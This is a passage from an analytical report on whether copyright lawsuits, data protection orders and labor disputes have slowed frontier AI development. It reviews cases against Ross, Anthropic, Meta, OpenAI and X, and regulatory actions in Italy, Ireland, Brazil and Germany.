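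This study's weakness is its comparison group. The researchers had trouble finding apps unaffected by the GDPR, which covers any app that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns argue that the lack of a control group probably led the researchers to overestimate how many apps were removed because of the law. For example, if Google removed old or low-quality apps in the same months, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly include those removals in the GDPR's effect.

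A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues provides some independent evidence that the effect is real. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the damage because it could not reach developers who had left the business. Of the GDPR studies, it gives the most support to a slowdown, since apps that are never launched have not simply moved elsewhere. But most apps are cheap products with uncertain prospects, and small added costs can end such a project far more easily than a frontier training run.

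*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) examined more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with technology for tasks such as advertising. In the week after enforcement of the law began, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. Sites that faced larger potential penalties dropped more suppliers.

Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the large ones gained a greater share of a smaller market. Market concentration, the degree to which a few companies dominate a market, rose by 17%. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), adds that the increase came mainly among suppliers that use personal data. Janßen and colleagues write in their summary of this research that the drop in the number of suppliers did not last.

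This fits the outcome in which claims raise costs that incumbents are better able to bear. It is not displacement as defined here, because the large suppliers were under the same law as the small ones. The same outcome could occur in AI if a data rule forced small developers to give up while the leaders hired more lawyers. That would reduce the number of competitors but might not change the date of the next frontier model.

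### Why frontier training is hard to study this way

These studies measure name recall, programmers' activity, share prices, or the behavior of firms that mostly do not build AI. None measures how long a frontier developer takes to reach a given level of capability. A study that did would face two problems that better data alone could not solve.

One difficulty in measuring how copyright suits affect AI development is the lack of a comparison group. Several leading American developers have faced similar suits over the same few years, so researchers cannot use any of them to see what would have happened without the suits. Chinese developers work under different copyright rules, but American export controls also limit their access to advanced chips. If they fell behind or caught up, researchers could not easily tell how much of the change came from copyright.

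The other is the small number of frontier models. Demirer and colleagues averaged over thousands of firms, but only a few companies train frontier models, and each releases only a few a year. OpenAI's releases have been so unevenly spaced that researchers could not use release dates alone to detect a two-month delay caused by a lawsuit.

Licensing deals might offer a better natural experiment. When a publisher gives one developer access to its archive and refuses the others, researchers could compare how each developer's scores on the same tests change with its next model. The tests would need to measure skills such as programming and scientific reasoning, since tests of name recall would again be open to Sag's objection. Researchers would also need to know whether the other developers had copied the archive before the deal, which companies rarely disclose unless a court makes them.

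## What copyright suits against AI developers have done so far

*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map from the case-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows that copyright owners had filed 138 suits against AI companies in the United States by August 29, 2026. That is triple the 46 listed at the end of June 2025 in the site's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024, since updated). No public record shows any of these suits stopping a frontier training run. The clearest case of a suit stopping a developer involved a small legal start-up that never built a frontier model.

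### Ross Intelligence

Ross built a search engine for lawyers that took a question in plain language and returned relevant passages from about 10 million public-domain court opinions. To teach the program which passages answered which questions, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its database, Westlaw.

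Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in May 2020. That December, before any judge had decided whether it had infringed copyright, Ross announced that it would close. In its closing statement, Ross blamed the cost of the suit and its failure to raise more money while the case went on. LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) adds that the suit kept Ross from exploring a sale, and that insurance would pay for its defense. Ross's explanation is plausible, since a new investor's money might have ended up with Thomson Reuters, though a failing company has reason to blame an opponent.

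On September 29, 2026, more than five years after Ross went out of business, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not used them fairly. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each of the four fair use factors. Ross argued that its purpose was new because its users never saw a headnote. The judges answered that both companies used the headnotes to help people find law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". The headnotes were largely factual, which counted slightly in Ross's favor.

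Ross also pointed out that it had taken well under a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. But the judges thought it had taken more than it needed, because it could have written its questions from the free court opinions. The effect on the market counted against Ross because it had advertised its product as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross's warning that a ruling against it would stall AI development did not change the outcome.

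In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's program was not generative AI. It only returned existing text. A chatbot developer can argue, as Ross could not, that its model writes things the training works never contained. The trial judge had limited his 2025 ruling in the same way, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported at the time. Even so, copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning on chatbots almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A newspaper could argue, for instance, that a chatbot answering questions about the day's news has the same purpose as the newspaper.

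Lawyers still got AI research tools without Ross. Thomson Reuters trained an AI search function for Westlaw on its own headnotes, and in 2023 it bought Casetext, a company whose legal assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The suit therefore mostly changed who supplied the technology, a mild form of displacement toward a company that needed no permission because it owned the data.

### Anthropic's pirated books

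*Bartz v. Anthropic* has cost a frontier developer more than any other copyright suit. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in August 2024. Evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022 and kept them in a central library, from which it chose books for training. It later built a second collection by buying and scanning printed books.

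In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each way Anthropic had used the books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Training was fair use because it served a very different purpose from reading, and the authors suing Anthropic had not claimed that its model, Claude, gave users copies of their books. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, since Anthropic replaced the paper copy with a digital one. But Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library, because Anthropic had kept those copies whether or not it planned to train on them, and buying a book later did not excuse the earlier download. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies and the resulting damages.

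The following month Alsup let the three authors represent other copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. If the three had sued alone over ten books, the statutory maximum would have been $1.5 million. The final class covered about 480,000 books, or about 7% of the number of downloaded files, largely because there were duplicates and the class was limited to books with timely copyright registrations. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the decision, arguing that the size of the possible award put it under enormous pressure to settle. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion before the appeals court took up the request, about three months before the trial was due to start.

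Under the settlement, Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, but it did not have to delete, retrain or withdraw any model. Anthropic said in the settlement that it had not used the pirated files to build any model it had released. If that is correct, even an order against every model trained on those files would not have affected its commercial products. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on September 25, 2025, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four days later. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

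The agreement covers only past conduct, so it doesn't license future training, and authors can still sue if Claude's answers copy their work. But Alsup had already described a lawful way to get the same books, which was to buy print copies and scan them. If secondhand copies cost $10 each, seven million would cost $70 million, excluding scanning, or less than a twentieth of the settlement. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training, and other judges can disagree with it.

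Some authors left the class because they wanted more than the settlement's roughly $3,000 per book. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity over pirated books. They sued as individuals, arguing that class actions let AI companies settle valuable claims cheaply. Individual suits could bring higher payments per book, but six writers cannot threaten a company with damages for hundreds of thousands of books.

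### Meta and the theory of market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same federal district, also ruled for a developer but explained how later plaintiffs might win. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors had sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. They argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because even prompts designed to extract the text had produced no more than 50 words from any of the books. He rejected the second because authors can demand fees only for uses that require permission, and he had yet to decide whether Meta's use did.

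Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, was much stronger. If people use a model to write thousands of romance novels, readers may buy fewer novels by human authors, even if none of the new novels copies an existing one. Training would then have reduced the value of the books that made it possible. Chhabria expected this kind of harm to defeat the fair use defense in many cases. But the plaintiffs had barely raised the argument and offered no real evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the ruling as one in which training is usually not fair use but Meta won "due to poor lawyering" by its opponents.

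Alsup had dismissed a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison failed because a model lets one person produce vast numbers of works very quickly. Neither ruling decides the question for other cases, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both depended on the evidence the parties presented. Chhabria's decision binds only the 13 authors, because they had not sued on behalf of a class. Other claims in the case were still heading for trial in July 2026, and Contreras lists a newer suit against Meta by publishers and authors.

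Chhabria was more sympathetic to authors than Alsup was, but he called the suggestion that rulings against developers would stop AI "ridiculous". He wrote that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from their models would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as badly as they claimed.

Market dilution is also poorly matched to catastrophic risk. The theory is strongest against a model whose cheap fiction is sold to the public. A company that used a model only in-house, to write code or do AI research, would put no competing novels on the market, so authors would have much less harm to show. If courts accepted the theory, it could give developers a reason to restrict creative writing or keep a model private, without making them train a less capable one.

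### The consolidated case against OpenAI

The next major ruling on generative AI may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to his court, including those by the Authors Guild and the New York Times. The Times asked in its complaint for the destruction of every model trained on its articles, but nearly three years after it sued, no court has ordered any such model destroyed.

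By mid-November 2026, Stein had not ruled on the two sides' requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. In its request, Microsoft argues that training the model behind its Copilot assistant is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

Outside parties have filed 56 briefs, a sign of how widely people expect his decision to matter. Hendrix lists performers' and writers' unions, music companies and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the plaintiffs' side, and library associations, technology groups and the AI companies Midjourney and Runway on the other. According to Rijo, OpenAI has quoted 20 briefs in support of its position, including the US government's, and several of the briefs include arguments against the market dilution theory.

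Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither side but considers individual copyrights poorly suited to a harm as speculative and collective as competition from machine-written works. A novelist may lose sales to machine-written novels, but the model could almost certainly have produced them without that novelist's book. Sag accepts that a narrower form of indirect competition might count in the right case. He also argues that developers cannot license content at the scale of the internet.

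The trade group Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that a robust market for training licenses already exists. It needs this argument to show that unlicensed copying costs its members money. But if developers can readily buy licenses, a defeat for OpenAI would mostly raise its costs. Sag's view implies a greater risk of delay, because a developer that needed a license for every web page could not get them all at any price. Each side has a legal reason to describe the licensing market as it does, so neither description is good evidence of how quickly a developer could recover from losing a suit.

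The earlier rulings give only limited guidance. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes judges as moving toward agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but the firm is defending OpenAI. Stein does not have to follow Alsup, Chhabria or the Third Circuit, and he could decide that some facts need a jury.

The case has already affected OpenAI's operations. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, in case they contained evidence. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. The order shows that a court can burden a frontier developer long before the final judgment, although storing old conversations does not delay the training of a new model.

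### Song lyrics and music generators

Music publishers sought a more direct restriction on training. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude repeated them to users. They asked for a temporary injunction against using the lyrics to train future models. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, so Anthropic remained free to train on the lyrics while the case continued. She found that the proposed order was too vague about which songs it covered and that the publishers had not shown a harm that money could not repair.

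The publishers have since asked for summary judgment over 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). In a September filing, Anthropic said that building a general-purpose model required collecting nearly all the text publicly available online, and that it collected the lyrics as a byproduct (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026). The publishers had already argued that Anthropic can't justify copying their lyrics if it has no particular need for them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

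Anthropic may be right that it needs the whole web to train Claude but not any particular song. Meta's lawyers similarly argued in *Kadrey* that adding a single book changed Llama's test scores by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. If both companies are right, an injunction covering 499 songs would do almost nothing to Claude. A rule that let every website refuse to let AI developers train on its content could do much more, but no single plaintiff can win such a rule for everyone else. Both companies made these claims to win lawsuits, so the claims are weak evidence of what a frontier model needs.

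Judge Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026 without ruling (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She appeared open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

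The publishers are also pursuing a larger case, which Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes as a $3 billion suit over sheet music and songbooks. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November a judge dismissed their claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but that they may file a revised complaint.

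Record companies have had more effect on developers of music generators. They sued Suno and Udio in 2024, and some have since settled. Universal and Udio settled in October 2025 and planned a new service trained on licensed music. Udio also stopped letting users download the songs they made. Warner settled with Suno the following month, and Suno said it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones.

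Suno's plan to replace its main models is the best example of a suit changing how a developer trains its models. It also fits the expectation that copyright restricts developers most where material has no close substitute. But Suno did not present the agreement as a setback, and said its licensed models would be more advanced than the old ones. A song generator also has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

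### What developers changed and why

The best evidence of why developers changed their behavior comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. According to an internal document quoted in Alsup's ruling, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and asked him to obtain all the books in the world. He contacted a few publishers about licenses but let those conversations lapse, and the company bought and scanned printed books instead.

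Legal risk caused this documented change, but the Bartz suit did not, because it was filed about six months later. By then, authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, and music publishers had sued Anthropic, so a suit against one company could make another fear litigation. Anthropic responded by finding a lawful source of the same material, so its models did not have to do without books.

Meta's documents show that legal considerations discouraged licensing. Its staff looked into buying rights to books in early 2023, then stopped and turned to pirate libraries. One employee warned that licensing even a single book would make it harder to rely on fair use. Others were uneasy about the downloads, and the decision went up to senior management, but the company still chose to use LibGen, which was faster and riskier than licensing, despite its legal worries.

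Output filters are another response to these suits. In January 2025, Anthropic and the music publishers agreed, with Lee's approval, that the company would keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. The agreement also gave the publishers a way to complain if the safeguards failed. Such a filter reduces the legal risk with little effect on the model's other abilities, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

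The effect of lawsuits on the growth in licensing is harder to establish. Suno's agreement with Warner ended a suit, so the connection is explicit. The connection is less clear for news licenses. OpenAI signed its first major one, with the Associated Press, in July 2023, five months before the New York Times sued. A license can give a developer paywalled archives, clean files and new articles as well as protection from a lawsuit. Sag's brief argues that licenses bought for access or to avoid litigation do not prove that a broader market for training rights exists.

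Developers have also become more secretive about training data, partly for reasons other than copyright suits. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the main datasets and how much of each it used. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the dataset, citing competition and safety. Meta's first Llama paper named Books3 in February 2023, but its Llama 2 paper that July described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Authors first sued Meta 11 days before it released Llama 2, probably too late to explain the change. An internal Meta memo from the *Kadrey* case gave a different reason for caution, that press coverage of pirated data could weaken the company's position with regulators.

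Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, the research group behind the Common Pile, wrote in June 2025 that copyright suits had greatly reduced companies' openness about training without meaningfully changing where they got their data. Researchers at some companies had told her that lawsuits were the reason they could not publish work on data. EleutherAI campaigns for open datasets, so Biderman has an interest, and the researchers she cited are anonymous. If she is right, the suits have made models harder for outsiders to study while doing little to slow their development. That could be bad for safety, since outside researchers need to know what was in a model's training data to tell whether it worked out a dangerous answer or reproduced it from that data.

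The authors suing OpenAI want to know why the company deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022, before the case began. On November 24, 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over internal messages about the deletion, Law360 reported. OpenAI may have replaced the datasets with better ones, so the deletion alone does not show that it gave up useful data.

### Delays that would leave no public trace

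If a developer's lawyers hold back a dataset for two months, the public sees only the finished model. The company rarely announces its original schedule and has no reason to tell customers that the model would have been ready sooner. Its discussions with the lawyers would normally be privileged, so it could withhold them from its opponents in court. The authors suing OpenAI had to fight for its lawyers' messages even though those messages concerned datasets that no longer existed.

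Authors' lawyers also have little reason to ask in discovery whether a suit delayed a training run, because the answer would not help them prove infringement. They want to know whether a company copied a book, what it knew about the source and how much it earned. The documents mostly cover older models, and evidence about GPT-4 cannot show how OpenAI planned later models.

A delay that affected every leading developer would be especially hard to see, since none would fall noticeably behind the others. Better algorithms and computing power could also hide the loss, since a model might be better than its predecessor but still worse than it would have been with the missing text. Companies may also keep their most capable models internal for months, so release dates would not show when developers first reached a given level of capability.

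The record makes a delay of a year or more unlikely. If copyright suits had set the whole frontier back that far, developers would probably have told the courts, since they argue that adverse rulings would harm American AI and a specific example would help them. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing stronger models while the cases against them grew. A delay of a few weeks is much harder to rule out. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, during the early months of its effort to replace pirated books with purchased ones. Nobody outside the company can tell whether either model would have come out sooner if its staff had been less worried about the law.

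## What data protection orders have done so far

Privacy regulators have restricted AI companies within days or weeks, while most copyright plaintiffs have waited years for a ruling. Between March 2023 and January 2025, privacy regulators intervened against OpenAI, Meta, X and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each restriction covered people in one country or region, and none of these regulators made a company delete a model.

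### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The ban's wording covered training as well as the chatbot. OpenAI responded by shutting off ChatGPT in Italy, but it kept its existing models, which it had almost certainly trained on text about Italians.

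Less than two weeks later, the Garante offered to suspend the ban, subject to nine conditions listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven of them. It had to tell people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, how it used their data in training, and give them a way to object. It also had to correct false statements about a person or, if that was technically impossible, erase the person's data. The other conditions included an age check and an information campaign in the Italian media.

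The most important condition for training concerned OpenAI's legal basis for using people's conversations. The company had justified this use as part of its contract with users. The Garante told it to rely on either consent or legitimate interest instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which let it continue unless a user objected, whereas consent would have required each user's agreement.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), OpenAI had given European users a setting that kept their conversations out of training, and had updated its privacy notice a day earlier. None of these changes required retraining a model.

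The formal investigation took far longer. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 3% of the estimated computing cost of a frontier training run, and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. Among other violations, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it started training on personal data.

A Rome court annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, because the Garante lacked the power to issue it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland had become the lead authority on February 15, 2024, when its regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the judge held that any case still undecided on that date had to go to Ireland.

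*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, questions whether Ireland can punish OpenAI for what it did before it had an Irish office. If it cannot, no regulator can. The fine was the only final decision by a European regulator on the launch of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The four-week block therefore changed more at OpenAI than the three years of proceedings that followed.

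### Meta's pause on European posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults in Europe. In June it told users that training would start on June 26. After the DPC raised concerns, Meta agreed to pause the plan, and the DPC (2024) welcomed the decision on June 14. ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) confirms that the British regulator had also asked for a pause. Meta revived its British plans that September.

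The pause in the EU lasted much longer, partly because the DPC wanted regulators across Europe to agree on the rules. It asked the EDPB for an opinion in September and received *Opinion 28/2024* in December. Meta then revised its plan and started training on May 27, 2025, eleven months later than intended.

According to the DPC (2025), Meta in the meantime gave users longer notice and an easier objection form, and improved its methods for removing identifying details and filtering the model's answers. It did not have to ask for consent, and it had never planned to use private posts.

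Two weeks before Meta began the training, the German consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to ban the company from relying on legitimate interest to use public Facebook and Instagram posts. The group did not ask for a ban on Meta's other planned source, people's conversations with its AI.

The court refused on May 23, after the kind of quick review used in urgent cases. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and no equally effective method that was less intrusive on privacy. In weighing that interest against users' rights, the judges relied on search engines already being able to find the posts. Users could also object or make their posts private, and Meta planned to leave out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

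The consumer group also argued that Meta's plan to put Facebook and Instagram posts in the same dataset would breach the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The judges decided that "combining" meant linking a particular person's records, though they acknowledged that some legal scholars read the law more broadly.

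Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that Hamburg's privacy regulator also opened urgent proceedings and wanted to stop training on Germans' data for at least three months. But Facultas (2025), an Austrian legal publisher, reports that the regulator told the Cologne court it saw no legal problem. The regulator did not impose a ban. That August, another German court rejected a Dutch foundation's request to stop the training because it found the matter was no longer urgent.

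### X in Ireland and Meta in Brazil

The DPC was more forceful with X, whose users' posts were used to train Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead regulator had used this power against an AI developer before. X agreed on August 8 to stop using the disputed data and made the promise permanent in September, which ended the court case.

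X's undertaking covered only European users' public posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1, 2024, a period of less than three months. It did not settle whether X could use other posts, and in April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, moved even faster against Meta. On July 2, 2024, six days after Meta's new privacy policy took effect, the ANPD suspended the part that allowed training on Brazilians' public posts. It doubted that legitimate interest was a sufficient ground, especially since posts can reveal sensitive facts and may come from children. It also thought Meta had told users too little and made it too hard to object.

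Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, for each day it disobeyed the order. A full year of fines would have cost about $3.3 million, less than 1% of the computing cost of a frontier training run. Meta complied anyway and also switched off some AI features in Brazil. It presumably cared more about further penalties and its position in a large market than about the daily fine.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on August 30, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude data from people under 18. The outcome resembled Europe's, but Brazil reached it in two months because a single authority could decide when Meta had done enough.

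### Restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on January 20, 2025, and its chatbot quickly became popular in Europe. The Garante asked the company on January 28 what personal data it collected and whether it used that data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante banned it from processing Italian users' data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026.

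DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea, suspending new downloads there in February 2025 and resuming them in April after revising its privacy policy. In June, the Berlin regulator asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app in Germany because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection. The complaint did not address whether DeepSeek could train on that data.

These restrictions had little effect on the models themselves. DeepSeek trains in China and publishes its weights, so an Italian company could download R1 and run it on its own computers despite the ban. OpenAI had changed its practices to return to the Italian market, but DeepSeek had less reason to change its own if it could attract users and developers elsewhere.

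*Establish, Then Escape?* points out that a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek in parallel because it has no office in the EU. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an office in one EU country before the regulators decided.

### Legitimate interest and the right to object

Most disputes over training depend on whether a developer must get people's consent before using their personal data or can use it unless they object. Roughly 260 million people in the EU use Facebook each month. If 10% of them responded to a notice about AI training, Meta could use the posts of 234 million people under a right to object, but only 26 million under a consent rule. Most people ignore such notices, so the choice of rule affects the amount of data far more than the design of the form does.

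A consent rule would be almost impossible to follow for scraped web pages, which is the strongest practical argument for letting companies rely on legitimate interest instead. Critics reply that someone who posted a holiday photo in 2010 could not have expected a company to train AI on it. People without an account may also appear in other people's posts and never hear about the right to object. The Cologne court gave more weight to the safeguards than to these concerns, but its preliminary ruling does not bind courts or regulators in other countries.

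The GDPR gives people the right to object, for reasons related to their particular situation, to a company's use of their data. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Meta's objection form did not require users to justify their objections. If someone objects before training, Meta can leave that person's posts out of the dataset.

An objection made after training is much harder to satisfy. The developer can delete the stored posts and keep them out of the next model, but it cannot easily find and remove their influence on billions of weights. It could retrain the model without them, but that would be far too expensive to do for one person's request. Researchers are working on ways to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but these methods are unreliable and can damage the model's other abilities. The DPC's insistence on longer notice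 was therefore important, because it gave people time to object before training, when an objection could still be fully effective.

Pesch (2025), a legal scholar, agrees with the EDPB that a model's weights can contain personal data. If they do, people could seek erasure from the model itself. The risk varies by product, and a tool that transcribes voice messages is far less likely to reveal someone's details than a public chatbot. Hamburg's regulator had argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, but Pesch cites two independent sources who report that the regulator abandoned this view at the Cologne hearing.

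In practice, developers mostly filter the model's output. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. Such a block, like the filters against reproducing song lyrics, does not delay development of the next model.

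### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article on AI in its Digital Omnibus package. The article would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

EU governments resisted the article for months. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed it in April 2026. A compromise text in June deleted it after their ambassadors failed to agree, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. But on October 21 the Council, where the governments negotiate, adopted a position that restored it as Article 88 bis.

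That article would let companies process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes this as writing into law a practice that many developers already follow, though its legality is disputed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) notes that people would keep their right to object.

Critics expect a much bigger change. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would in effect presume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights, even for decades-old data and people who have never used its products. If so, the last step of the legitimate-interest test would almost disappear. If KIberblick is right, regulators could still apply the test, but developers would be more confident of passing it. Either way, the change would reduce the legal uncertainty that helped the DPC persuade Meta to wait.

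The governments were not unanimous. noyb says Germany supported the change, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against the Council's position along with Austria and Estonia. Both accounts could be accurate, because the German objections Rudl describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

As of December 2026, the GDPR itself has not changed. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the political groups in Parliament were still far from agreement in early October.

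### Whether any order delayed a frontier model

The table compares each restriction with the first major model or update the developer released after the restriction began. Grok's developer is xAI, which was a separate company from X at the time.

| Company and place | Restriction began | What stopped | How long | Next major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | March 2023 | ChatGPT for users in Italy | Four weeks | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
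| Meta, EU | June 2024 | Planned training on Europeans' public posts | 11 months past the planned start | Llama 3.1, July 2024 |
| Meta, Brazil | July 2024 | Training on Brazilians' public posts | Two months | Llama 3.1, July 2024 |
| X, EU | August 2024 | Training Grok on about three months of posts | Permanent | Grok-2, August 2024 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | January 2025 | Processing of Italian users' data | Still in force in March 2026 | V3 update, March 2025 |

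The Italian block had little frontier training to interrupt. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about two weeks before the block. In mid-April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may have lost four weeks of Italian conversations that it could have used to improve later models, but it still had conversations from the rest of the world.

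Meta's pause is a better test because it lasted longer and directly concerned training. Llama 3.1 came out a few weeks into the pause, so Meta had probably completed most of the work already. Llama 4, released in April 2025, is stronger evidence because Meta had still not begun training on the European posts. The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was delayed, but press reports in May attributed the delay to its disappointing performance.

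Meta told the Cologne court that it needed European users' posts mainly to adapt its AI to regional customs. EU users make up less than a tenth of Facebook's users worldwide, so even a complete ban on using their posts would have left Meta with most of its public posts, as well as the text it collected from the web.

The pause had a clearer effect on Meta's product in Europe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Pauses European GenAI Development Over Privacy Concerns* reported that the pause kept the company from launching its AI assistant there. Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on European posts, and said the underlying model had not been trained on them. Meta was therefore able to launch in Europe without the data, though the lack of it may have made the assistant worse at local topics.

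xAI announced Grok-2 five days after X gave its undertaking. By then it had presumably finished most of the training, so this release alone says little about the value of the lost posts. Grok 3 followed in February 2025. DeepSeek also kept improving its models after the Italian ban, which applied to data from a small part of its potential market.

As with the copyright suits, a delay of a few weeks to frontier development is hard to rule out. A long delay is unlikely, because developers kept their chips, existing models and nearly all their other data under the restrictions.

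Regulators could have a much larger effect if they applied the same rules to scraped web pages, which contain personal data from every country. A developer cannot reliably identify all the Italians in trillions of words. The Garante's first order against OpenAI was broad enough to raise this problem because it banned the processing of personal data about anyone in Italy. A regulator can check whether a chatbot is available in Rome by opening the website, but it needs the company's records or cooperation to check a dataset in the United States. The Garante settled for notices and tools for objecting to data processing, which let OpenAI restore the service without rebuilding its training data.

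## What strikes, union contracts and data workers' suits have done so far

Privacy regulators dealt with the companies that train AI models, but most labor disputes over AI are with other companies. Actors and writers bargain with film studios, game publishers and advertisers, which mostly use AI that others built. Data workers usually work for contractors hired by AI developers.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

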